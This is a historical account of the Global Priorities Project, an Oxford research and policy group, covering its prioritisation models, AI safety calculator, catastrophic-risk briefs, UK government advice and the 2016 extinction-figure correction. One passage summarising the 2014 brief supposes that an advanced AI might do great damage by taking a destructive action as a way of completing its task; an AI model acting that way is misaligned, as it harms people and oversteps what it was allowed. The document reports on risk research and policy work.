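# The Global Priorities Project (2014–2017): its policy work, its wind-down and what passed to the Future of Humanity Institute

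## How the project began and how it studied priorities, 2014–2015

The Global Priorities Project (GPP) was a small research and policy group in Oxford, active from January 2014 to early 2017. It was run jointly by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford research institute that closed in April 2024. Its staff looked for ways to compare very different efforts to improve the world and advised governments, mainly Britain's, on catastrophic risk. CEA absorbed the project in July 2016, and the policy work moved to FHI in early 2017.

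Effective altruism, the movement behind the charity, uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It was still new in 2014. In *Cause prioritization research* (2014), Katja Grace described a movement mostly of young people, with centres in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Comparisons of charities at the time usually stayed within one field, such as comparing treatments for different diseases. Cause prioritisation research compares problem areas, such as health in poor countries and basic biology, to find which deserve the next unit of money or effort.

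Grace made the case for such research with a short calculation. Donors give more than $300 billion a year. If $5 million of research made 0.1% of that money 5% more effective for ten years, the gain would equal $150 million of extra giving. The percentages are guesses, and the result depends on donors acting on what they read. Grace found only three think tanks and nonprofits searching for the highest-priority causes, with about $3 million a year between them, and estimated that GPP had one researcher.

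Much of the project's work concerned very large-scale risks. In a 2016 report, GPP defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that kills roughly a tenth of the world's population or does comparable harm. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered.

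### Staff and money

GPP started in January 2014. Its lead researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, spent three quarters of his working time on it, and others at CEA and FHI, notably Niel Bowerman, spent less. CEA treated it as a trial, and *Special projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2014) lists it among the activities that a Special Projects team was incubating before CEA chose which to expand. In March 2014 Cotton-Barratt estimated the total effort at about one and a half full-time people, according to Grace's notes, *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*. He found it hard to count because some of the meetings would have happened under another name without GPP.

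Sebastian Farquhar joined full time in January 2015 to do research and manage projects. That July he became CEA's executive director and halved his time on GPP. By the autumn of 2015 the project had used about 34 person-months of work, 14 in 2014 and 20 in 2015. Cotton-Barratt contributed 16, Farquhar 7, Bowerman 2, summer interns 8 and everyone else 1. A little over a third of this work, roughly one person-year, went on policy.

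Lack of money limited the project's growth. In *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*, a question-and-answer session of March 2015, Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt said they had hundreds of ideas that they had no staff to pursue. They wanted £100,000 by the end of May. Of this, £20,000–25,000 would bring the existing reserves up to twelve months, and £35,000–40,000 would pay for one more member of staff for a year, including office space and administration. They also wanted a full year of that staff cost in the bank before hiring, so that they could offer credible job security. The project did grow. Farquhar later gave the 2016 budget as roughly £220,000, a significant part of it paid through FHI, and guessed that about 40% of GPP's funding came from outside effective altruism.

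### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt thought much of the value of early work lay in methods that other people could later use to prioritise better. He favoured using numbers, with reservations. He told Grace that the best quantified models of effects in the distant future might still be worse than qualitative arguments, but that an explicit model at least lets people argue about what is wrong with it.

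His main contribution began as a side question from a 2014 policy brief on new technologies, about how to compare research projects when nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how hard they are. An analyst can estimate the cost of a hard task like giving every child a laptop, but nobody can do that for achieving nuclear fusion or proving a conjecture. Funders still have to choose between such projects, so they implicitly guess how hard each one is.

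In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) assumed for simplicity that spending a certain amount, D, solves a problem completely and that spending any less achieves nothing. His method is for people who are very unsure about D, meaning roughly that, for any amount X, they would put the chance of D lying between X and 10X at no more than 30%.

The beliefs of someone so unsure must stretch over several orders of magnitude, and they probably do so fairly smoothly. He therefore approximated them as flat on a logarithmic scale, running from x, the point where a solution first becomes plausible, to a high figure y. On such a scale D is as likely to fall between $1 million and $2 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. The chance that a total spend of z is enough equals the share of the scale that z has covered:

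chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The formula implies diminishing returns. If a problem might need anything from $1 million to $10 billion, every doubling of total spending adds ln 2 / ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. Doubling from $1 million to $2 million costs $1 million, while doubling from $5 billion to $10 billion costs $5 billion for the same gain. Differentiating the formula gives the chance that one further unit of money succeeds, 1/(z ln(y/x)). If funders have already spent z without success, they can rule out every value of D below z, and the chance becomes 1/(z ln(y/z)). Both expressions contain the factor 1/z, so an extra dollar matters less the more has already been spent.

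The flat line is only a local approximation, and it fails where people know more. For example, if a slow, repetitive method would certainly work at a known price, beliefs cluster around that price. Cotton-Barratt also tried a Pareto distribution, which follows from assuming no knowledge of scale, and again found a chance proportional to 1/z.

A chance of success is not yet a value. Cotton-Barratt's follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), deals with the fact that someone else would often have solved the problem later. What an extra dollar buys is an earlier solution. If a field spends R dollars a year, one more dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. Suppose that having the solution a year sooner is worth B, that other funders do not react, and that spending grows at a steady rate. The logarithmic scale then implies the same chance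 of success each year until total spending reaches y. Adding up the years gives:

value of an extra dollar ≈ p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

Here z is total spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. The growth rate cancels out because faster growth brings success sooner but also makes an extra dollar a smaller share of the effort.

For fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached a hundred times its level so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22. Changing the hundred to ten thousand only halves the answer, to $11. But an error in the annual benefit changes the answer in proportion, and the $1,000 billion was a round number. Cotton-Barratt thought his modelling assumptions would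 usually put the result out by a factor of perhaps two or three. That margin excludes errors in the inputs, and he said the fusion numbers needed better research.

The formula resembles a checklist already in use. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser within effective altruism, judged causes informally by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale corresponds to B, neglectedness to 1/R, and tractability to p/ln(y/z). Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce this checklist, and he took the match as some evidence for it. Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate, but it seldom changes the formula's answer by more than about a factor of ten, provided that a solution is possible and might come easily.

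He then extended the argument from single problems to whole fields. If a field contains many problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, researchers who solve the easiest first will get about the same benefit from each doubling of effort. Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to simulate a less favourable case, in which researchers divide their effort equally among 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. With logarithmic returns, extra work after 1,000 units of effort would be a fifth as valuable as after 200, and in the simulation it was about a quarter as valuable. The companion post, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), compared the prediction with data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and past research progress, and found support for it.

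The idea outlasted the project. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a later forum post, quotes Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, as tending to think of returns to grantmaking "as logarithmic by default". The reference given is Cotton-Barratt's model. For GiveWell's charities, Open Philanthropy used a curve on which returns diminish more slowly.

### Preparing for risks that may come early

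Diminishing returns also bear on when to work on a risk. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who contributed to GPP, had argued that people who want to reduce existential risk should mostly start by setting a course and building up the field, and leave direct work for later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to do direct work sooner. Nobody knows when a given risk will arrive. If it arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on it, so each piece of work done in time counts for more. Only people working now can prepare for that case, since future researchers will be able to help only if the risk arrives later.

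His example was artificial intelligence (AI). He compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years ahead, and multiplied three ratios, using the median guesses of a handful of FHI researchers:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, because people see the near future more clearly.
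- The late case would receive 10 times as much work in total before anyone needed the solution.

The product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as one on the late case. A rival model assumed that work attracts more work, so a field grows in proportion to its present size. The comparison then depends on how much work has already been done, and the median guess was that the late case had received three times as much as the early case. That gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the late case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that too few people might be preparing for early arrival.

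The numbers support no stronger conclusion, because only five to eight people gave estimates for each ratio and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and the highest 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. The qualitative argument assumes only that returns diminish and that there will be more workers later than now. He also suspected a bias against the early case, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, even if the choice was right.

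The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, funded work on better estimates. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar 2016) gives the recommended grant as $119,670. The plan was to take forecasts of AI's arrival from existing work, measure short-sightedness from the record of past predictions, and ask experts about the rest. By September 2016, Max Dalton, a former GPP intern, had built a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress on a safety problem. The model suited technical research better than work on strategy, where progress is harder to measure.

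### A calculator and a flowchart

*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* (2015) introduced the AI safety calculator, one of two simpler tools that reached more readers than the papers did. The calculator estimated the chance that one person's career in AI safety would avert an existential catastrophe. Users entered the total risk from advanced AI, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the research community would prevent, and the community's eventual size. Its makers expected the answer to be within a few orders of magnitude of the truth. They argued that, because fewer than 10 billion living people share a large influence over the future, anyone whose result was much worse than one in 10 billion could probably use their share of that influence better elsewhere.

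That threshold excludes very little. Suppose a user puts the risk at 1% and thinks that doubling a community of 10,000 would prevent 1% of the bad outcomes. Each of the 10,000 newcomers would then reduce the risk by an average of one in 100 million, a hundred times the threshold. One commenter on the post objected that the tool had replaced one baffling question with two others. Another pointed out that the tool used the field's final size, although early researchers probably matter more than late ones. The reply was that accounting for this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

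The flowchart was for people choosing a cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a summer intern, did much of the work on it, according to *Cause selection: a flowchart* (2015). Readers answered questions such as whether anyone can permanently improve society, and followed the arrows to the causes their answers tended to favour. It was meant to show which disagreements change the choice of cause. Moore (2015) quotes its creators' warning that it "shouldn't be followed blindly". By autumn 2015, the flowchart had drawn about 1,500 page views and the calculator about 1,800, compared with 100 to 500 for a typical GPP page.

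### Many routes, and doubts about breadth

Cotton-Barratt planned this spread of work from the start, intending to try different kinds of project and then keep the most valuable. Within three months the group had shifted some effort away from policy to see what else might work. But Farquhar guessed, shortly before he joined, that GPP's biggest advantage lay in tools for policy rather than tools for effective altruists.

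By March 2015 the Global Priorities Project had turned its approach into a procedure. Each piece of work tested one route to influence, such as a short primer for officials, a detailed proposal for lobby groups to take up, or specific corrections to a method that a government already used. After trying one route, the team gave similar work lower priority to learn about the others. They planned to do this for about six months and then concentrate on whichever model looked best. The candidates included a policy think tank, a consultancy that evaluates policies, and an academic body that would try to establish prioritisation as a discipline. The plan could produce only limited evidence, because the results of policy work vary enormously and Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt expected to wait 5 to 15 years for much of the benefit. They admitted that they would never have a satisfactory sample.

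Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt also had doubts about GPP's breadth. An organisation that compares all causes belongs to no established community of decision-makers. GPP could form a few good relationships in many fields, which helped its staff to learn, but this might leave it "too weak to push new policy on our own". Their solution was to hand finished proposals to specialist groups, which would then push for them. They did not know whether this would work, and thought the difficulty might force them to narrow their focus. They also saw a possible advantage, since the difficulty could explain why so few others had tried.

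Six months later, GPP's leaders had not settled on one model. GPP still did both prioritisation and policy work, and they still valued both, but they now accepted that the two did not have to be in one organisation and were considering a clearer separation. They also wanted to move beyond existential risk, which was attracting more attention from others than it had a year before, but their funding at the time was for existential risk work.

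## The first policy brief and work with the UK government, 2014–2016

Catastrophic risk had been the main subject of GPP's policy work since its first year. In September 2014 the project and three academic groups produced a policy brief for governments, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks*. GPP later took credit for coordinating and writing it, but only two of the seven authors, Bowerman and Cotton-Barratt, listed GPP as an affiliation. The others included FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, and two of its researchers, Ord and Nick Beckstead.

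The brief used nuclear weapons as its precedent. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki only six years after Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about such weapons, so a government that waits until a technology is almost ready may act too late. Nuclear weapons need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard, but the brief predicted that the next dangerous technologies would be within reach of small countries and even terrorist groups.

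### Four technologies and a market failure

The first technology discussed was synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems. Natural selection limits how destructive a disease can become, and the authors feared that engineered diseases would escape those limits. Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate, for example by pumping sulphate particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. One country suffering from global warming might do this alone, although scientists poorly understood the side effects, which could include drought, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer.

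Distributed manufacturing makes products without central factories. People had already used 3D printers to make working guns. The authors' extreme case was a small home machine that builds objects with atomic precision. Such a machine would make arms control much harder and could set off an arms race.

The last technology the brief discussed was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think and plan across all the areas that humans can. The brief said AGI might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, giving whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else. AGI might also do great damage by accident, if a destructive action was a way of completing its task. The brief cited a 2012 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 10% chance that AGI able to do most human jobs would exist within two decades, and a 50% chance that it would exist by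 2050. Forecasts in 2026 still differ widely.

The brief gave several reasons why markets and governments would do too little about these risks. Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, so even a large country that pays for it captures only a small part of the value. The lack of precedent makes this worse, because countries that share the cost of a public good must first agree on how big the danger is, whereas in an ordinary market a few speculators can put a price on an unfamiliar danger.

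Politics adds further obstacles. The costs of regulation fall on regulators and a few industries, which have good reason to lobby against it, while the many people it protects may never notice the benefit. Much of that benefit goes to future generations, who have no vote, and politicians facing an election soon have little incentive to act for them.

### The $200 billion estimate

To show the economic stakes, the authors estimated what it would be worth each year to insure the world against a technological catastrophe. They started with world output of $70 trillion a year and assumed that it would never grow. They then applied a discount rate of 3%, which means that they counted a dollar next year as worth about 3% less than a dollar today. The present value of a constant yearly sum that continues for ever is the sum divided by the discount rate:

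$70 trillion / 0.03 ≈ $2,333 trillion

They rounded this down to $2,000 trillion. For the risk, they took a 10% chance of catastrophe over the coming century and spread it evenly, which gives 0.1% a year. Finally, they assumed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of civilisation:

$2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 = $0.2 trillion, or $200 billion a year

That is about 0.3% of world output. The estimate is proportional to each input except the discount rate, and doubling that rate halves the estimate. Only the $70 trillion is a measurement. The 10% came from people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who put the chance at more than 10%. They were probably more worried than most experts. The loss of a tenth is an assumption, which the authors called conservative. Dividing both the probability and the loss by ten would reduce the estimate to $2 billion a year, while assuming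 that a catastrophe would destroy everything would raise it to $2 trillion.

Spreading the risk evenly over the century also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. The authors expected most of the danger to come from technologies that did not yet exist, so the risk in 2014 was presumably below the century's average. The $200 billion figure is also the value of removing the whole risk. A policy that removed 1% of it would be worth $2 billion a year, but the estimate doesn't help judge how much any particular policy would remove.

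Other simplifications make the figure too low. The calculation assumes no economic growth, no special aversion to very large losses, and no value for science, art or moral progress. It also leaves out most of what the authors thought was at stake in human extinction. They quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted about ten million years, as long as a typical successful species. The calculation is too uncertain to set a budget and works best as an argument that even a small risk deserves substantial funding.

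### What the authors proposed

The authors did not think anyone knew enough to design policies against specific disasters. They wanted governments to learn more first, by paying scientists to report on dangers in their own fields and by adding these technologies to official risk registers. They also suggested an independent review like the Stern Review, which the British government had commissioned on the economics of climate change.

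Other proposals were for governments to give new institutions explicit duties to future generations, encourage a safety culture like the nuclear industry's, and set up a contact point where scientists could report concerns anonymously. Governments could also require institutes that do dangerous research to insure against catastrophic accidents, an idea GPP later developed at length.

For the longer term, the authors listed measures for particular technologies. They wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and check customers' identities. They also proposed broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, early-warning systems for disease at ports, and subsidies for secure virtual environments in which to test AI. Poorer countries could receive safe technologies in return for setting up safety and monitoring systems, an arrangement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The authors called the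 list a starting point for policy experts to revise.

### A hard year in Whitehall

The brief came out of a wider attempt to interest British politicians and officials in effective altruism. Bowerman (2014) reported that September that CEA had held more than a dozen meetings with UK policymakers over the previous year, and that most of its proposals had quickly turned out to lack political support. The team had devised hundreds of options, including ways to reduce poverty, animal suffering and the risk of extinction, but policymakers set nearly all of them aside without further investigation. Many would have cost the government money. Others were politically difficult. Shelters against global catastrophes seemed too weird, more immigration was too unpopular, and special interests could block minimum sizes for pig crates.

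Two ideas about new technologies got further before they failed. One was an international panel on biotechnology risks, modelled on the panel that summarises climate science for governments. Stephen Stedman, a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations, had already explored the idea with more than fifty experts. No senior expert would champion it, partly because people in the field did not agree on what to do. The incentives also differed from those in climate science, where raising the alarm had brought in more money. Biologists who raised it would be asking for limits on their own research. Stedman concluded that the panel was unlikely to happen and returned the rest of the funding.

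The other idea was an inquiry by a science committee of the House of Commons or the House of Lords. This was attractive because the government has to answer such a committee's report in writing. But these committees mainly weigh the views of witnesses, and hardly anyone had studied what governments should do about existential risk, so the team expected weak recommendations. It also thought that sympathetic members could spend their time better.

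Policymakers were quicker than Bowerman had expected to accept that new technologies posed a problem. They then expected the team to supply solutions, the area where it had least to offer. Even FHI's researchers disagreed about key parts of the answer. Bowerman also regretted not knowing more about what the government was already doing. The team decided to put more effort into finding solutions and building support for them, and to approach officials mainly when an opportunity arose.

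### A chapter for the chief scientist

Bowerman reported two successes from that year. The brief had circulated widely through several departments, where senior civil servants, advisers and politicians had read it. The group had also been invited to write for the annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The claim about readers comes from Bowerman, who co-wrote the brief, and he did not say that any of them acted on it. The group's chapter in the annual report is on the public record.

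Beckstead and Ord wrote *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) for a volume about innovation, whose benefits they described first. Average British income had risen more than sevenfold in 150 years, and life expectancy had doubled from about 40 to 80. These gains were net of the harm from ordinary accidents, so technology had clearly been worth its risks so far. Beckstead and Ord were concerned about rare risks large enough to outweigh these gains.

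They argued that such risks come mainly from human activity. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural events had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is less than 2%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. Humanity's close ancestor *Homo erectus* lasted about 18,000 centuries, and the same reasoning suggests a risk below 1 in 5,000 per century. Beckstead and Ord wrote that the chance of surviving 18,000 centuries at that risk would also be below 2%. The correct figure is about 2.7%, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

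Humanity's long history of surviving natural disasters offers little reassurance about new weapons. No such record exists for technology, and the little evidence available is worrying. President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A civilisation that runs risks like that seems unlikely to last another 500 centuries, though this inference depends on Kennedy's guess about a single crisis, and a nuclear war might not end humanity.

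They had concrete examples for biology. In 2001 Australian researchers modifying mousepox, a normally mild disease of mice, accidentally made it kill 60% of infected animals, including some that were immune to the original. Other laboratories had modified a form of bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of that work said it helped with vaccines and disease surveillance, while opponents doubted it helped much with either.

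Beckstead and Ord treated AI more carefully than the brief had. The 2012 survey had gone to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and only 29 had replied. Their median estimate was an 8% chance that advanced AI would be extremely bad for humanity, though the brief had printed 7%. Beckstead and Ord warned readers not to take the figures at face value, because AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in predicting their effects on society, and past predictions about AI had a mixed record. They also described a 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers that had been sceptical of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence, and criticised it for giving no reasons and inviting nobody who was worried. From this conflicting evidence they concluded only that the government could not rule out the risk and should study it.

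Their recommendations were correspondingly modest, asking the government to include existential risks in its horizon-scanning, risk assessments and research. They left out distributed manufacturing, the $200 billion estimate and most of the brief's proposals.

In 2015 GPP reported that the brief had led to the invitation. A year earlier Bowerman had listed the brief's circulation and the invitation side by side, without saying that one caused the other. The brief clearly supplied much of the chapter's material, since the two share several passages almost word for word, including their account of why governments underinvest. It is harder to tell how much credit for the chapter belongs to GPP. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced it, the institute named Ord and Beckstead as its own researchers and did not mention GPP. The volume carried a notice that its contents were not government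 policy, and the chapter is no evidence that policy changed. Still, GPP had gained an official audience for its argument, which is a real achievement for a project with one or two staff.

### The National Risk Assessment

GPP's most specific claim of influence concerned the National Risk Assessment, the government's internal ranking of possible emergencies. Officials assessed each emergency by its likelihood and its impact. GPP's staff thought parts of the method for assessing impact had no sound basis. They sent the responsible team a short document suggesting improvements, met the team, and then sent a second document.

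By autumn 2015 the officials were finishing a review of their methods. GPP understood they had made some changes in the direction it had recommended. It thought it had made up a good fraction of those asking for the changes, and acknowledged that others had asked for at least some of them. When it reported this, GPP did not say which parts of the scoring it had criticised or what the officials had changed.

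To see why such details can matter, suppose officials multiply likelihood by an impact score from 1 to 5, and give the top score to anything that kills more than 1,000 people. A flood that kills 2,000 and a pandemic that kills 200,000 would both score 5 for impact. If the flood were twice as likely, it would rank above the pandemic, even though the pandemic's expected death toll would be fifty times as high. GPP hoped that better scoring would reorder some of the government's concerns, improve the allocation of research money and spread to other large risk assessments.

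Boyd and Wilson later showed that choices about time horizon, discount rate, scenario and decision rule affect where a risk ranks in national risk assessments, and that governments often leave these choices unexplained. They also found that these assessments omit almost all of the largest risks. These findings make it plausible that GPP had found a real problem, though its criticism may have been different.

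Later government publications neither confirm nor refute the claim. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes a system in which departments judge the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The UK Government (2025) reported "extensive reforms" to the assessment in recent years. Both came long after the 2015 review and neither credits GPP, so the claim rests on GPP's own account. GPP qualified it carefully, and a small change to a ranking that guides national planning could have been worth far more than the few days' work it probably took.

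### Advice on aid and artificial intelligence

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made the broadest claims in late 2016, after it had absorbed the project. In *Fundraising for 2017* (2016), it told donors that its policy staff had advised the Department for International Development, which ran Britain's overseas aid, on how to choose and plan projects. The advice was meant to make officials pay more attention to cost-effectiveness, and it also covered how much priority to give pandemics.

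CEA believed that its work had helped policymakers to set priorities in development, research funding and risk management, "affecting billions of annual spending". That phrase refers to the size of the budgets involved, not the amount redirected. CEA named no aid project that the department had started, stopped or changed because of the advice. It acknowledged that its impact was hard to judge, because many people contribute to any policy, results take a long time to appear, and nobody can easily tell what would have happened otherwise. CEA based its judgement on conversations with colleagues in policy roles, and said only that the work "may have had" a significant impact. These caveats were reasonable, but the document was an appeal for money, so CEA had an interest in showing that its work had been effective.

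CEA also reported advising Parliament and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the long-term implications of AI. The White House office was looking for views at the time, since it held a series of workshops on AI in 2016 and opened its own review. CEA did not say what it told the office or what use anyone made of the advice.

The advice to Parliament is much better documented. In March 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI, similar to the kind Bowerman's team had given up on two years before. The committee opened it after asking the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, which the government was unable to produce. GPP had not prompted the inquiry, but it submitted written evidence jointly with FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

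Cotton-Barratt appeared before the committee on 24 May as a research fellow of FHI. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), he told members that the average expert thought human-level AI was as likely as not to arrive by some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He advised them not to try to settle the long-term questions yet. He said that rules written for current systems should still work if the systems became much more capable, and that people should keep a meaningful role in important decisions. He also wanted more research into how AI systems reach their conclusions, and said that too few people were working on it.

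The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) in October. The report quoted Cotton-Barratt on Britain's intellectual lead in studying the effects of AI, and cited the joint submission's main proposal, a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would develop principles for the use of AI, advise the government on regulation and encourage public debate. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers.

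GPP could claim only part of the credit for this recommendation. The campaign group Future Advocacy had also asked for a commission on the Warnock model. Nesta, an innovation charity, had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission in February, before the inquiry began. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, praised Warnock's example at the same hearing as Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt himself was lukewarm when a member asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, replying that the council on data ethics the government was already planning might be enough for the moment and that Parliament might need to return to the question in a few years.

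CEA told donors that a standing body to monitor AI, which it had recommended "alongside others", was likely to be created. It did not name the country, but the description fits the select committee's proposal. The committee could only make recommendations, and the government had not yet formally responded. UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page dates that response to 16 January 2017, several weeks after CEA's appeal.

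## The papers of 2016 and 2017 on catastrophe, diplomacy and research insurance

In April 2016, during the parliamentary inquiry into AI, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit, published *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). GPP staff had written the report with Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI, and it brought the project's work on catastrophe to a much wider public. It compared the worst dangers facing humanity, covered how they affect one another and suggested who should deal with them.

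The report's threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of about a tenth of the world's population, is high. Robinson Meyer reviewed the historical record in an article for The Atlantic, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), and found only two events in the past two thousand years that clearly qualify: the Plague of Justinian, which killed 13–17% of humanity in 541 and 542, and the Black Death, which killed more than 10% in the 1340s. The First World War killed about 1%, the influenza that followed it between 2.5% and 5%, and the Second World War about 3%.

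The authors separated ongoing risks, which could strike at any time, from emerging risks, which may be unlikely today but could grow, IFLScience reported. Nuclear war is an ongoing risk, and AI is an emerging one. According to BioEdge, the authors ranked natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the most serious and likely threats over the next five years. In Gizmodo's summary, extreme climate change, geoengineering and AI came next, and asteroids and supervolcanoes were the least likely. The authors expected such lists to become outdated quickly, because hardly anyone could have predicted nuclear weapons forty years before they existed.

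Farquhar told Meyer that many of the remedies, such as cutting warhead stockpiles or greenhouse gas emissions, were specific to one danger. Others would help with several. For example, foods that need little sunlight would make it easier to survive a winter caused by a volcano or a nuclear war. Farquhar also wanted an ombudsman or a committee to represent future generations. He compared these measures to wearing a seat belt, which people do even though they probably won't crash on any one journey.

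### The extinction figure

The report also caused trouble by giving a full page to the claim that a typical person was over five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash. The claim was based on the Stern Review's figure of a 0.1% chance of extinction each year.

Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change assumed, rather than estimated, a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. His team used this figure in deciding how much weight to give the welfare of people far in the future. Many economists give future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Stern thought this unethical and accepted only the possibility that nobody would be left to enjoy it as a reason to discount welfare itself, so the team included that possibility in its model.

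At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, welfare a century ahead keeps 0.999^100, or about 90%, of its present weight. At 3% it would keep less than 5%. The small discount also keeps the total finite, since a constant level of welfare that continues for ever adds up to a thousand years' worth at 0.1%, but to infinity with no discount. The assumption works for this purpose, but it also implies, strangely, that humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

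Over a century, a yearly chance of 0.1% becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

The "five times" figure depends on which road deaths the comparison includes. The World Health Organization estimated about 1.25 million worldwide in 2013, or roughly 17 per 100,000 people. That is a yearly risk of 0.017%, and 0.1% is nearly six times as high, so the claim fits the average person worldwide. Meyer applied it to the average American but gave the American odds of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, which makes the ratio more than nine. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, used the same odds in Fortune.

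A critic on Tumblr soon pointed out that Stern had never offered the 0.1% as a measurement. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) quotes the critic's verdict that FHI "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". GPP published an erratum that accepted the main point and linked to the critique. It also asked The Atlantic for a correction, and the magazine told readers that it had presented a modelling assumption "as a vetted scholarly estimate". The correction misstated the figure as .01 instead of 0.1%. Copies of *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* on other sites kept the original claim.

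Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, examined the affair in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). The report's main text said that Stern "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which Sandman called technically accurate but misleading. The full-page version described the figure as an "estimate", which he called false. Its authors had acknowledged elsewhere in the report that nobody can reliably estimate the yearly risk of extinction. Sandman and GPP still disagreed about how deliberate the distortion was.

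Sandman thought GPP had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect to correct the mistake, and that it hardly affected the report's argument. The case for preparing for unlikely disasters doesn't depend on the figure, but the comparison with car crashes, to which the authors gave a whole page, does. They may have found 0.1% unremarkable because the 2014 brief had used the same yearly rate, though for a catastrophe rather than extinction.

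### Choosing proposals for diplomats

By then GPP had begun a project for Finland's foreign ministry, which wanted to know what the international community should do about existential risk. The resulting report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, came out early in 2017, during the reorganisation that ended GPP, and was launched at the Finnish Embassy in London. GPP's name is on every page of the report, but the University of Oxford's news item about the launch, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, credits the work to FHI.

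The team started by collecting as many ideas as it could. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that in February 2016 twenty academics and policymakers from five countries met in Oxford and proposed more than 140 objectives for the next five to ten years. Different groups' lists overlapped little, so there were probably many more ideas to find. The participants then ranked the objectives by impact and tractability. Their top three were events about existential risk alongside conferences such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics.

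Many of the highest-ranked ideas would build the capacity to deal with existential risk later, for example through more research or greater awareness. Participants often gave lower ratings to measures that would reduce a risk directly, such as persuading a large country to hold six months' supply of food and fertiliser. The organisers suggested that participants might have favoured the kind of work they knew, or that the field might have been too young for direct measures to be the best choice. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The final report leaned towards the second, arguing that capacity-building suits dangers that nobody yet knows how to address, while direct work is more feasible for familiar ones such as nuclear war.

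The project held three workshops in all, in Oxford and at the ministry in Helsinki, and more than 50 researchers and policymakers helped select the proposals. The published count starts at 107, so the team had presumably merged or discarded some of the February ideas. The team removed duplicates and proposals that were too vague to act on, that only one organisation could carry out, or that had little relevance to diplomats.

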